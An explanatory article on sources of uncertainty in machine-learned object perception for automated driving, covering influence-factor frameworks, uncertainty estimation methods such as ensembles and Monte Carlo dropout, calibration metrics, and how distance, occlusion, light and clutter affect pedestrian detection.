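# What makes machine-learned object perception in self-driving cars uncertain, and how each factor's effect is measured

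## What perceptual uncertainty is and where it comes from

Object perception is the part of an automated driving system that finds the objects around the vehicle using data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), assigns each object a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and estimates its position and motion. The system uses these estimates to plan and control the vehicle's movements. The core of object perception is usually a detector, a model trained on labelled examples to find, classify and locate objects in sensor data.

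Perceptual uncertainty is the doubt about the true state of a scene that remains after the sensors have recorded it and the detector has interpreted the recording. Suppose a woman stands at the kerb at dusk, and a parked car hides her legs from an approaching vehicle. The detector may output "pedestrian, standing", "pedestrian, walking", or nothing. None of these outputs establishes with certainty what is at the kerb, and the vehicle may need to brake for one but not for another.

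An influence factor is any property of the scene, sensors, data, labels, model or operating conditions that changes perceptual uncertainty. Dusk and the parked car are both influence factors. Others arise months before the encounter, such as the choice of which streets to record and the labeling of people in the recordings.

### From recorded scenes to a detection

Most detectors are trained by supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer. Developers first define the objects the detector must find and the conditions in which the vehicle will drive itself. Those conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). In his University of Waterloo slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Czarnecki gives road types, geographic area, time of day, traffic and weather as examples of what an ODD specifies.

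Cars with sensors then record scenes. The recordings are always a sample of what the ODD allows, so they contain only some of the possible pedestrians and kerbs. Human labellers mark each person in the recordings and assign the class. During training, software adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs on the recorded images match the labels as closely as possible. Developers keep some labelled scenes out of training as a test set. They run the finished model on these scenes and count how often its output differs from the labels.

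The last stage is inference, in which the model, its parameters now fixed, receives live images and produces an estimate for the woman at the kerb. The live images have no labels, so no system on board the vehicle can verify the estimate.

### The perception triangle

Krzysztof Czarnecki and Rick Salay gave this process a schematic form in a position paper for a 2018 workshop on AI safety engineering. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, draw perception as a triangle whose corners are the real-world situation, the sensory data and the concept. A concept is the description that perception has to fill in; for a pedestrian it includes pose, extent, motion and activity. Each side of the triangle is a link between two corners:

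- The semantics of the concept link it to the situations that count as instances of it.
- The sensory channel, meaning the whole path from the object to the sensor, turns the situation into data such as images and radar returns.
- The perception algorithm interprets the data and produces a filled-in description.

Perception therefore goes from the situation to the sensory data and then to the concept, and it can lose information at either step. In the paper's example, a pedestrian's true state is "standing still", but the algorithm produces several hypotheses about it. A probability distribution over the possible states can express this uncertainty. Some algorithms compute such a distribution, while others return only a single best guess, so engineers have to reason about its uncertainty from what they know of the system, such as test results.

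Supervised learning involves two of these triangles. The first describes development, where labellers interpret the data and training produces a model from their labels. The second describes operation, where the model interprets data by itself. Uncertainty can enter at any corner or side of either triangle, or through differences between the two.

### The argument from measurement

The case for tracing all these entry points comes from metrology, the science of measurement. Its standard reference is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains. The guide's main text, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), defines error as the result of a measurement minus a true value, and adds that nobody can determine a true value, so error in this strict sense is unknowable. A laboratory can still state an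 uncertainty, which is the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the quantity, given the observations and the laboratory's other knowledge. The guide's current introduction, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), describes uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement.

The quality of such a statement depends on how well it accounts for the sources of uncertainty. JCGM lists ten common sources, including incomplete definition of the quantity, unrepresentative sampling, poor knowledge of environmental conditions, personal bias in reading an instrument, and finite resolution. The list needs to be more complete when the required accuracy is higher. For example, the length of a one-metre steel bar must be stated with the temperature and pressure at which it holds if it is given to the nearest micrometre, but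 not if it is given to the nearest millimetre. JCGM warns that omitting a source that contributes meaningfully can lead to wrong decisions.

Czarnecki and Salay propose applying the same duty to every perception task. A classifier's accuracy on a test set is one of several observable quantities relevant to its uncertainty in the field, as are the test set's quality and representativeness. In *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki states that true accuracy is unknowable and that accuracy in machine learning is only accuracy with respect to the test set.

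Unlike physicists, testers of a detector have labels to use as the right answers. In its guide, JCGM accepts that a measurement may be viewed as determining a device's error when the uncertainty of the reference standard is negligible for the test. A carefully labelled test set comes close to meeting this condition for clear scenes. It falls short where the labellers had to guess at a shape behind a parked car, and it provides no reference for scenes that nobody recorded.

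A harder problem is that the GUM deals mainly with physical quantities. The distance to the woman at the kerb is a physical quantity, but her class is not, because no value lies halfway between "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Metrologists call a class label a nominal property, and *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) notes that neither the GUM nor the standard vocabulary of metrology covers the uncertainty of such properties. The guide's recommendation to list and assess sources of uncertainty is easy to apply to detectors, but its arithmetic is less directly applicable because it uses standard deviations.

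### Seven influence factors

Czarnecki and Salay work through the two triangles and identify seven factors. For most factors, they propose a way to measure the factor or its effect.

| Factor | Definition | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| F1 Concept | The object definition allows different interpretations | Expert review; statistics on disagreement between labellers, with their feedback |
| F2 Development coverage | The degree to which training and test scenes cover the concept and the ODD | Counts of scene features from additional labels; field testing to find unforeseen situations |
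| F3 Scene | The structure of the situation limits what anyone could observe of the object | Distance, occlusion, illumination and clutter, with tests of their effect |
| F4 Sensors | Sensing mode, range, resolution, noise, calibration or placement limits the information sensed | Sensitivity studies with a trained model |
| F5 Labels | Labellers disagree or make mistakes | Established methods for assessing and combining the labels of several people |
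| F6 Model | It is uncertain what the model has learned and what it will output | Confidence measures at run time, for example from Bayesian deep learning |
| F7 Operational domain | It is uncertain whether training adequately reflected the scenes and sensors met in operation | Frequency of inputs that a novelty detector flags |

Bayesian deep learning treats the model's parameters as uncertain and derives a prediction's uncertainty from theirs. A novelty detector can be an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training images. If it reconstructs a new image badly, the image probably differs from the training data.

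The table also mixes different kinds of measurement. Distance and occlusion describe the scene, but don't show how much they affect a given detector. Czarnecki calls them surrogate measures, adds others such as atmospheric visibility and crowding, and compares them with test-set accuracy and the network's uncertainty estimates to judge whether the data cover enough. The confidence measure for F6, however, is an output of the model being examined. A low value indicates a weakness that developers should diagnose, but a high value is weaker evidence that the model is right, because a model can be confident and wrong.

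Nor are the factors independent of each other. Czarnecki and Salay trace these dependencies:

- An unclear concept (F1) leaves developers unsure which scenes are relevant (F2) and leads labellers to different interpretations (F5).
- Poor visibility in the scene (F3) and limited sensors (F4) make labelling less certain (F5), because labellers work from the recorded data.
- Gaps in coverage (F2) increase model uncertainty (F6), and through it perceptual uncertainty.

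The woman at the kerb illustrates the dependency on the concept. The paper defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle, so whether she counts depends on whether the road includes its edge. Labellers may disagree about whether to mark her, and a developer who reads the definition narrowly may never look for kerbside scenes.

Dusk can affect her detection in two ways. It removes information from the live image, and it may also have caused labellers to overlook people in the earlier recordings, so that training rewarded the model for overlooking them too. An experiment that varies only the light in the test images measures the first effect but not the second. Measuring the seven factors one at a time and adding up the results may also count some effects twice. JCGM similarly cautions that the entries in its own list may depend on one another.

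Listing sources is also limited because, according to the guide, an effect that nobody has recognised cannot be included in the evaluation but still contributes to the error. Czarnecki and Salay encounter this limit under F2, where extra labels show how often known features occur in the data, but only extensive testing and data collection in the field can reveal situations that the developers had no reason to imagine.

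### Three classes instead of seven factors

Kläs and Vollmer published a coarser classification in the same year, sorting the sources of uncertainty by the point at which developers can detect and treat them. Kläs (2018) explains the classes in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, using traffic-sign recognition as an example.

Model fit is the uncertainty inherent in the learned model, and is measured by the error rate on test data. Data quality covers the additional uncertainty caused by poor input, such as images with low resolution, bad light or poor focus. Scope compliance concerns how likely it is that the model is being used in the setting its developers built and tested it for. A recogniser tested on German signs is out of scope on American roads. It can also become out of scope within Germany, where the authorities introduced, changed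 or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. The three classes form nested layers, with model fit at the centre.

Neither paper compares the two schemes, but most of the seven factors fit naturally into one of the three classes. The model (F6) belongs to model fit, as does the part of coverage (F2) that concerns training data. The scene (F3) and the sensors (F4) belong mostly to data quality. The operational domain (F7) belongs to scope compliance, as does the other part of coverage, which concerns whether the test set represents the intended scope. A sensor that has become misaligned since training could go under data quality or scope compliance.

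Concept (F1) and labels (F5) fit badly into Kläs and Vollmer's three classes. Their "data quality" refers to the input during use, so it doesn't cover faulty training labels. Those show up, if at all, in the error rate that stands for model fit, where they can't be distinguished from the model's own mistakes. The three classes are more useful to a practitioner who wants to correct an error rate for fog or a dirty lens, but the seven factors are better for investigating why the error rate is what it is.

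Both schemes are conceptual, and neither paper measured the size of any effect. A factor's place in the list doesn't indicate its importance. Czarnecki and Salay describe their framework as a first step and leave the systematic analysis of the measures and their effects to later work.

### Errors, estimates and effects

Measuring how each factor affects perception requires distinguishing the observed error rate from estimated uncertainty. The observed error rate is how often the detector is wrong under stated conditions, judged against reference labels. Estimated uncertainty is a value that the detector, or a second model attached to it, outputs for a single prediction. If a detector labels a woman at the kerb "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.6, its output is correct despite the high estimated uncertainty. It could also label her a signpost with a confidence of 0.99, which would be an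 error with low estimated uncertainty.

One good reason to produce the estimate separately is that, as Kläs explains, training tends to discard information that doesn't help recognise an object, such as the image's low resolution, even though an uncertainty estimate needs it. He also points out that an uncertainty estimate cannot be checked on a single prediction, only across many. For example, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 should be right. This agreement between reported confidence and observed frequency is called calibration.

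Uncertainty can also be classified by what would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, so more training data should not remove it. More suitable data should reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. If the parked car hides so much of the woman that the visible part could equally be a signpost, the uncertainty is aleatoric. It is epistemic if she is in plain view but leans on crutches, and the training data contained nobody on crutches.

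In *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) apply the two terms to Czarnecki and Salay's list. They assign sensor properties (F4) to aleatoric uncertainty and model uncertainty (F6) to epistemic uncertainty. They treat coverage (F2) and operational domain (F7) as forms of distribution shift, a difference between the data used in development and the data encountered in operation.

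The border between the two kinds of uncertainty is not fixed, because aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of sensors. A second camera with a view past the parked car would resolve the ambiguity about the woman. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) finds that the theory has no commonly accepted standard yet, and that researchers have put far more work into quantifying the two kinds of uncertainty than into studying their sources.

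Finally, a factor can have a strong effect and still matter little overall. Sensitivity is how much uncertainty changes when one factor changes by a stated amount. Contribution is the share of total uncertainty due to a factor, which depends on sensitivity and on how often and how far the factor varies. In an invented example, fog raises the rate of missed pedestrians by 20 percentage points and is present for 1 per cent of pedestrian encounters, while dusk raises it by 4 points and is present for 15 per cent. Averaged over all encounters, fog adds 0.2 points and dusk adds 0.6. The detector is five times as sensitive to fog, but dusk contributes three times as much, though the order could reverse in a foggier region.

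JCGM makes the same distinction for measurements. A sensitivity coefficient gives the change in the result per unit of change in an input, and multiplying it by the input's uncertainty gives that input's contribution to the uncertainty of the result. The guide also describes how to find the coefficient experimentally, by varying one input and holding the rest constant. For a detector, this procedure can miss an interaction, a joint effect of two factors that differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, fog at dusk may well make a detector miss more pedestrians than the separate effects of fog and dusk added together.

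## How a detector's uncertainty is measured

A tester must choose what to measure before saying how much fog harms a detector. Fog may make the detector miss a larger share of pedestrians, shift its boxes away from the people they mark, or lower its reported confidence, but not necessarily all three. Missed pedestrians and displaced boxes are observed errors, while reported confidence is an estimate of uncertainty.

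### What a detector outputs

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a class score and a box. The class score is a number between 0 and 1, which most systems treat as confidence. The box gives the object's position and size, in pixels for a camera image or in metres for a 3D detector. Some detectors also output a variance for each box parameter, which estimates how far the true value may lie from the stated one. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses a 3D box with separate uncertainties for the position of the centre, the size and the heading.

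Detectors usually produce many more boxes than there are objects. The detection transformer (DETR), a common design, outputs a fixed number of boxes per image, typically several hundred. Training pairs one prediction with each labelled object and treats the rest as background. According to Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, the network therefore learns to give one box per object a meaningful score and to push the other scores towards zero, even when those boxes sit accurately on the object. A low score for a box around a pedestrian at the kerb could reflect real uncertainty about her, or the box could be a spare for someone another box already marks. Because software has to choose which boxes to keep, Park and colleagues argue that testers should evaluate the detector and the selection rule together.

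### Where the estimates come from

The class score is the easiest estimate to obtain, because the detector computes it anyway. It is often too high, because a network that already classifies its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by pushing scores towards 1. Developers can correct this after training with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to scores. They choose the number using labelled data kept out of training. Arnez and colleagues point out that the correction holds only for inputs that resemble those data.

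A variance output also needs only one pass through the network. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe how a network can learn it without any labels for uncertainty. For a true value y, an estimate ŷ and a reported variance σ², the training loss is

½ (y − ŷ)² / σ² + ½ log σ²

Suppose the estimate is 2 metres off. The loss is 2.0 with a variance of 1, about 1.2 with a variance of 4, and 1.5 with a variance of 16. It is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so the network minimises its loss by outputting a large variance for the kinds of input on which its estimates tend to be far off. Predicting the variance adds negligible computation. However, the variance covers only aleatoric uncertainty, and Kendall and Gal found that it did not rise on images unlike the training data.

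Measuring epistemic uncertainty requires estimating what different but equally defensible models would have output. Monte Carlo dropout does this with one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to prevent overfitting. If developers leave it on at run time, repeated passes over the same image give slightly different answers, and their spread serves as the estimate. A network that already contains dropout needs no redesign, but the repeated passes take time. Kendall and Gal needed 150 milliseconds for a single pass over a 640 × 480 image, and report that 50 passes often meant a fiftyfold slowdown, or 7.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 100 metres in that time. Newer hardware shortens both times but doesn't change the ratio between them. Restricting dropout to the last few layers does reduce the slowdown.

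An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point. In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on two driving tasks, estimating the depth of each pixel and assigning each pixel a class. They trained only on synthetic images and tested on real streets, to imitate unfamiliar conditions. The ensembles gave more reliable uncertainty estimates. On the depth task, their calibration improved as the number of networks grew, while Monte Carlo dropout's got worse with more passes. Run-time computation grows in proportion to the number of networks or passes, and an ensemble also multiplies the training work and memory.

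Neither task involved boxes, which are harder to average than pixel outputs. Every network in an ensemble outputs something for the same pixel, so those outputs are simple to average. With boxes, software must first decide which ones from different networks refer to the same object, and it needs a rule for networks that produced no box. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026), which concerns microscope images rather than roads, counts a missing box as a confidence of 0. If two of six networks detect the woman at the kerb with a confidence of 0.9 each, this rule gives an average of 0.3. Averaging only the two boxes gives 0.9 and hides the fact that the other four networks did not detect her.

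Researchers are also looking for substitutes that need less computation. Evidential learning trains one network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities, so a single pass gives both kinds of uncertainty. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) compares evidential learning with ensembles for automotive radar. Both methods use the same feature-extracting network, so a difference in results reflects the method and not the architecture.

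### Splitting the estimate in two

With several outputs for the same object, from an ensemble or from dropout passes, one can divide the uncertainty about its class into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The usual measure is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the classes. It is 1 bit when two classes are equally likely and 0 when one class is certain. Writing E for the average over the networks, the split is:

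- predictive entropy (the total): H(E[p])
- aleatoric part: E[H(p)]
- epistemic part: H(E[p]) − E[H(p)]

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' averaged scores. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of each network's own scores. The rest comes from disagreement between the networks, and it equals the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model. The table shows this calculation for two networks that each estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian rather than a signpost.

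| Network A | Network B | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same averaged score and total entropy. Only the split of that entropy shows whether both networks are uncertain or are fairly confident but disagree.

Box parameters have an equivalent split. In Kendall and Gal's formula, the total variance is the variance of the estimates plus the average of the reported variances. If one network places the woman at 20 metres and another at 24, each with a reported variance of 1 m², the disagreement contributes 4 m² and the noise 1 m². The total is 5 m², or a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres.

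The bottom row of the table may be unreliable. Two networks trained on the same recordings may have the same gap in what they learned and give the same wrong answer, in which case the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero. Experiments are needed to test whether aleatoric uncertainty responds to noise and epistemic uncertainty to missing data, as their names suggest.

### Deciding which detections are right

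To check any of these estimates, the tester needs a rule for matching detections to labelled objects. A matched detection counts as correct and is called a true positive, while an unmatched one is a false positive. Precision is the share of detections that are true positives, and the miss rate is the share of labelled objects that no detection matches.

For camera images, testers commonly require a minimum intersection over union, which is the area shared by the detected and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. The threshold is usually 0.5 or 0.75, which is strict for small objects. If a pedestrian's box is 0.6 metres wide and the detector places an identical box 0.3 metres to the side, the intersection over union is only one third. The benchmark of Beemelmanns and colleagues builds on nuScenes, a public driving dataset with camera, lidar and radar recordings. It follows the nuScenes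 rule that the centres of the detected and true boxes must lie within 2 metres of each other. This rule is lenient for pedestrians, because a detection counts as correct even if it places a woman standing at the kerb 1.9 metres out into the lane.

Precision also depends on the labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that some detectors scored higher on the KITTI driving dataset after its labels were revised, presumably because the revision added objects that the original labellers had left out, so detections that had counted as false alarms became correct.

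### Calibration scores

Beemelmanns and colleagues measure the calibration of class scores with the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). They sort detections into 25 bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with its precision:

D-ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) · |cᵢ − πᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of detections in bin i, n the total number of detections, cᵢ the average confidence in the bin and πᵢ its precision. Suppose a detector makes 100 detections in clear weather, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and a precision of 0.8, and 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and a precision of 0.65. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. If fog lowers the two precisions to 0.6 and 0.4 but leaves the confidences unchanged, the error rises to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26.

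In this invented case, overall precision falls from 74 to 52 per cent while average confidence stays at 0.78. A tester looking only at estimated uncertainty would conclude that fog had no effect. If the confidences had fallen along with precision, D-ECE would have stayed low, but about half the detections would still have been wrong. A low calibration error therefore does not show that a detector is accurate.

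D-ECE counts every match equally, however poor its position. The location-aware version (LaECE) replaces precision with average location quality. A matched detection counts as 1 − d/2, where d is the distance in metres between the detected and true centres, and a false positive counts as 0. The misplaced detection of the woman at the kerb counts as 0.05 instead of 1. If every correct detection in the clear-weather example were half a metre off, LaECE would be about 0.23, compared with a D-ECE of 0.08. Part of that increase arises because LaECE compares confidence with a measure that depends on distance, which the class score was not trained to predict.

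For box variances the benchmark uses the miscalibration area (MCA). A reported variance implies an interval around the estimate for every level p: the 50 per cent interval should contain the true value half the time, the 90 per cent interval nine times in ten. Let C(p) be the share of true positives whose labelled value actually falls inside. Then

MCA = ∫₀¹ |C(p) − p| dp

A score of zero is perfect, and 0.5 is the worst possible. A detector scores 0.5 if its intervals are so narrow that they never contain the true value. The calculation includes only boxes that the matching rule counts as true positives. A box 2.5 metres off is a false positive, so its badly wrong variance doesn't affect the score.

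Gustafsson and colleagues use a similar area and a measure of ranking. For the ranking, they sort predictions by estimated uncertainty and check how closely that order matches the order of the actual errors. They report both measures because a model that understates every uncertainty by the same factor can still rank its predictions perfectly.

A detector can get a perfect calibration score without distinguishing reliable detections from unreliable ones. If 50 detections have a precision of 0.9 and another 50 have a precision of 0.5, a detector that reports 0.7 for all of them has a D-ECE of zero. Proper scoring rules penalize this. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The most common one is negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Measured in bits, where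 lower is better, the detector that always reports 0.7 scores 0.88 on average, while one that reports 0.9 and 0.5 where they apply scores 0.73. Kendall and Gal's loss for variances is the same rule applied to a normal distribution.

Negative log-likelihood has drawbacks for comparing influence factors. It mixes accuracy and calibration, so the rise from 0.85 to 1.29 bits that fog causes in the earlier example doesn't show which of them got worse. It also has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. The Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, is also proper but is bounded. A proper rule doesn't guarantee good calibration on new data. Most classifiers are trained on negative log-likelihood and are still overconfident.

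### Thresholds and rare classes

Before evaluating a detector, testers discard boxes below a confidence threshold, and the choice of threshold affects every result. Suppose fog lowers the confidence score for the woman at the kerb from 0.35 to 0.25. With a threshold of 0.2, she still counts as a detection with high estimated uncertainty, but with a threshold of 0.3, she counts as a miss and is left out of the calibration data.

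Many studies measured calibration at a single threshold of 0.3. Park and colleagues say this threshold suits some DETR variants but not necessarily others. Beemelmanns and colleagues calculate each score at twelve thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60 and report the mean. They stop at 0.60 because rare classes might have no detections above it.

Rare classes also need separate treatment when calibration errors are averaged. If 950 car detections have a calibration error of 0.02 and 50 cyclist detections have an error of 0.30, the error over the pooled detections is at most 0.034, while the average of the two class errors is 0.16. The nuScenes-based benchmark averages the errors of its ten classes, which gives rare classes equal weight but also makes the result depend on the noisiest estimates, those from the classes with the fewest examples.

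### How the methods compare on driving detectors

Beemelmanns and colleagues applied the methods to PETR, a detector that uses six cameras, and to a lidar-based detector. They fitted the corrections on 40 per cent of the validation scenes and tested on the other 60 per cent. Monte Carlo dropout used six passes, and the ensemble used six networks. Accuracy is given as mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for detectors, which combines precision with the share of objects found. All values are percentages, with the camera detector's first and the lidar detector's second.

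| Method | D-ECE | MCA of box centre | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores and variance output | 8.6 / 15.5 | 4.4 / 4.7 | 38.3 / 54.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.5 / 16.5 | 35.9 / 31.6 | 36.9 / 51.8 |
| Ensemble | 9.1 / 16.0 | 28.9 / 23.1 | 33.2 / 50.8 |
| Raw outputs with a correction per class | 3.0 / 1.9 | 1.7 / 1.5 | 38.3 / 54.5 |

The two compute-heavy methods did no better than the unmodified detector on class scores and far worse on boxes. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the merging step. Scenes in nuScenes are crowded with small objects such as traffic cones and barriers, and the clustering algorithm groups neighbouring ones together. They tried other merging rules and twelve samples instead of six, but neither improved the results.

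This probably doesn't contradict the 2019 results for depth and pixel classes. Arnez and colleagues also rated ensembles best for calibration without later correction, but the ensemble studies they cite covered steering angles, traffic signs, pixel classes and depth, none of which requires merging boxes. The loss of accuracy in the table also suggests that merging is the problem, since averaging networks normally improves accuracy. In addition, the box column compares different quantities. The variances for dropout and the ensemble come from the spread of the merged boxes, while the variance output estimates noise. If six networks all predict nearly the same wrong position, the ensemble's variance will be close to zero.

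Sampling did better in other recent work. *GroupEnsemble* (2026), an ensemble-like method for DETR detectors that needs less computation, performed about as well as Monte Carlo dropout on three datasets. Combining the two outperformed full ensembles on certain metrics with much less computation.

The bottom row of the table is more useful in practice. Its class scores were corrected with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from reported confidence to observed precision. With a single curve for all ten classes, D-ECE was still 7.5 per cent for the camera detector and 9.9 per cent for the lidar detector. Fitting a separate curve for each class lowered it to the values shown. All these figures come from familiar data, whereas Beemelmanns and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the correction to how unfamiliar an object is to the network, is meant for distribution shift.

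### Objects that the detector misses

All the calibration scores in the benchmark are computed from detections, so they leave out pedestrians the detector misses, who have no box or confidence. Suppose a test route has 100 pedestrians, and the detector finds 80 in clear weather and 30 in fog. If those 30 are the nearest and easiest to detect, D-ECE may well improve in fog even though the number of missed pedestrians rises from 20 to 70. A study of any influence factor therefore has to report miss rates as well as calibration scores, under the same conditions and at the same threshold.

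Park and colleagues found the same flaw when they used such scores to choose a confidence threshold. Calibration error was lowest when nearly all predictions were discarded, whereas average precision was highest when all were kept. Their alternative, object-level calibration error, averages over labelled objects instead of detections. Each object receives a Brier score from the boxes that overlap it sufficiently, or 1.0 if there are none. If a detector finds one pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9, finds another with 0.6 and misses a third, they score 0.01, 0.16 and 1.0, an average of 0.39. When Park and colleagues computed the older scores and the new one on the same well-chosen boxes from six detectors, the results correlated at between 0.79 and 0.99, which suggests that the new score does measure calibration. Unlike the older scores, however, it is unaffected by a phantom pedestrian on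 an empty road, because there is no labelled object there to score.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists another candidate, expected global calibration error, which accounts for missed objects but has several parameters that the tester must set. According to the same review, LaECE does not account for missed objects.

These scores assess misses after the fact, using labels. On the road, the vehicle would need the probability that a stretch without detections is really free. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) note in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* that ordinary detectors do not provide this probability, and they built one that does. Their network estimates a density of object centres over the whole image. Adding up the density over a region gives the expected number of centres in it, Λ, and the probability that the region contains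 none is exp(−Λ). If Λ is 0.05, the region is free with a probability of about 95 per cent.

Riedlinger and colleagues tested this on Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, by drawing 50 random rectangles in each image and checking which contained no centre of an object's bounding box. For rectangles of 1,000 pixels, the calibration error was 0.003, compared with 0.22 for a network of the same architecture that classifies pixels. Such a network has to multiply the probabilities of "road" over all the pixels as though they were independent, and even if each is 0.999, the product over a thousand pixels is only 0.37. Checking only for centres makes the test easier, since a rectangle can cover a pedestrian's legs without containing the centre of her box. When no part of any box was allowed to touch the rectangle, the error rose to between 0.07 and 0.11, depending on the architecture.

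This makes the detector less accurate, with an mAP of 49 to 55 per cent against 59 per cent for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector. One version processed 16 images per second, while a comparable Faster R-CNN processed 29. Any omissions in the labels that define "free" also carry over into the probabilities.

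## The scene: distance, occlusion, light and clutter

A car's camera records a pedestrian as a patch of pixels, and a detector can't recover details missing from that patch. Distance makes the patch smaller, obstacles cover part of it, and poor light obscures it with noise. Clutter leaves the patch intact but surrounds it with similar-looking pixels.

### Distance

The simplest model of a camera treats the lens as a pinhole through which light travels in straight lines. Similar triangles then give the height h of an object in the image:

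h = f · H / Z

H is the object's real height, Z its distance and f the camera's focal length in pixels. Lidar pulses leave the sensor at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with distance. The table applies both rules to a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide, using a hypothetical camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a hypothetical lidar whose pulses are 0.4 degrees apart vertically and 0.2 degrees horizontally.

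| Distance | Height in image (pixels) | Area in image (pixels) | Lidar returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 340 | 34,000 | about 350 |
| 20 m | 170 | 8,500 | about 87 |
| 50 m | 68 | 1,360 | about 14 |
| 100 m | 34 | 340 | 3 or 4 |

Doubling a person's distance from the car halves her height in the image and cuts the number of pixels and lidar returns from her to a quarter. At 50 metres, the lidar pulses are 35 centimetres apart vertically, so only about five rows hit her.

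Distance also makes her position harder to estimate. If a detector's measurement of her height in the image is off by one pixel, the distance calculated from it is off by 3 centimetres at 10 metres, 74 centimetres at 50 metres and almost 3 metres at 100 metres. Even a perfect measurement of her height in the image leaves her distance uncertain, because a woman 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres looks as tall as one 1.6 metres tall at 47 metres.

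### Occlusion, light and clutter

How much an obstacle hides depends on where the camera is. Suppose the camera is at height c, and the top edge of a parked car's bonnet is at height b and distance d. The line of sight over that edge reaches a pedestrian at distance D at the height

y = c + (b − c) · D / d

and the car hides everything below y. With the camera at 1.3 metres, a bonnet 1 metre high at 15 metres and a pedestrian 3 metres behind it, y is 0.94 metres. That is 55 per cent of an adult of 1.7 metres but 94 per cent of a child of 1 metre. The 6 centimetres of the child that remain visible fill about 7 pixels of height in the invented camera's image. After the vehicle has moved 10 metres closer, 18 centimetres are visible and fill 45 pixels.

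Poor light makes an object harder to distinguish from its background. A camera pixel counts photons, and the count fluctuates randomly by about its square root, which is 1 per cent of 10,000 photons but 10 per cent of 100. If a pedestrian's coat is 5 per cent darker than the wall behind her, a single pixel can show the difference at 10,000 photons but not at 100. Averaging over many pixels makes the difference easier to detect, but this helps less when the pedestrian is far away and covers few pixels.

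Clutter, such as signs, posts and shop windows, gives the detector more chances to mistake an object for a person, or a person for an object. It removes no information unless the objects hide one another, as people in a crowd do. Its effect therefore depends more on what the model has learned than does the effect of a parked car blocking the view.

### Measuring the scene

To study these effects, testers need a number for each property. Czarnecki's surrogate measures include both range and scale, which are not interchangeable because a 1-metre child at 30 metres looks as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at 51 metres. Testers can measure range with lidar and scale by the height of the labelled box.

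Occlusion is harder to annotate because someone has to judge the size of the hidden part. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, estimated occlusion in real images from outlines of the visible parts. Smajić (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, built a model to make this estimate and illustrated it on four synthetic pedestrians whose true occlusion was known. The estimated ratios were 0.12, 0.86, 0.50 and 0.43, and the true ratios were 0.22, 0.95, 0.68 and 0.38. Four examples are too few to test the model, but sorting these pedestrians by their estimates into bands of 20 percentage points would put three of them in the wrong band.

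Illumination is also hard to measure. The average brightness of an image is a poor measure of the light on a woman standing in the shade on a sunny street. Bayzidi and colleagues also measured brightness inside each pedestrian's bounding box, but a dark coat lowers that value just as poor light does.

One crowding score adds up the overlaps between a pedestrian's box and all other pedestrian boxes, each as a share of the first pedestrian's box. An overlap counts less the more the two boxes differ in size. A neighbour of equal size who overlaps half the pedestrian's box adds 0.5 to the score. If the pedestrian's box lies entirely inside one four times as large, that overlap adds only 0.25, although the larger person may be hiding the pedestrian completely. The score therefore describes how closely people of similar size stand together, and is a poor substitute for a measure of occlusion.

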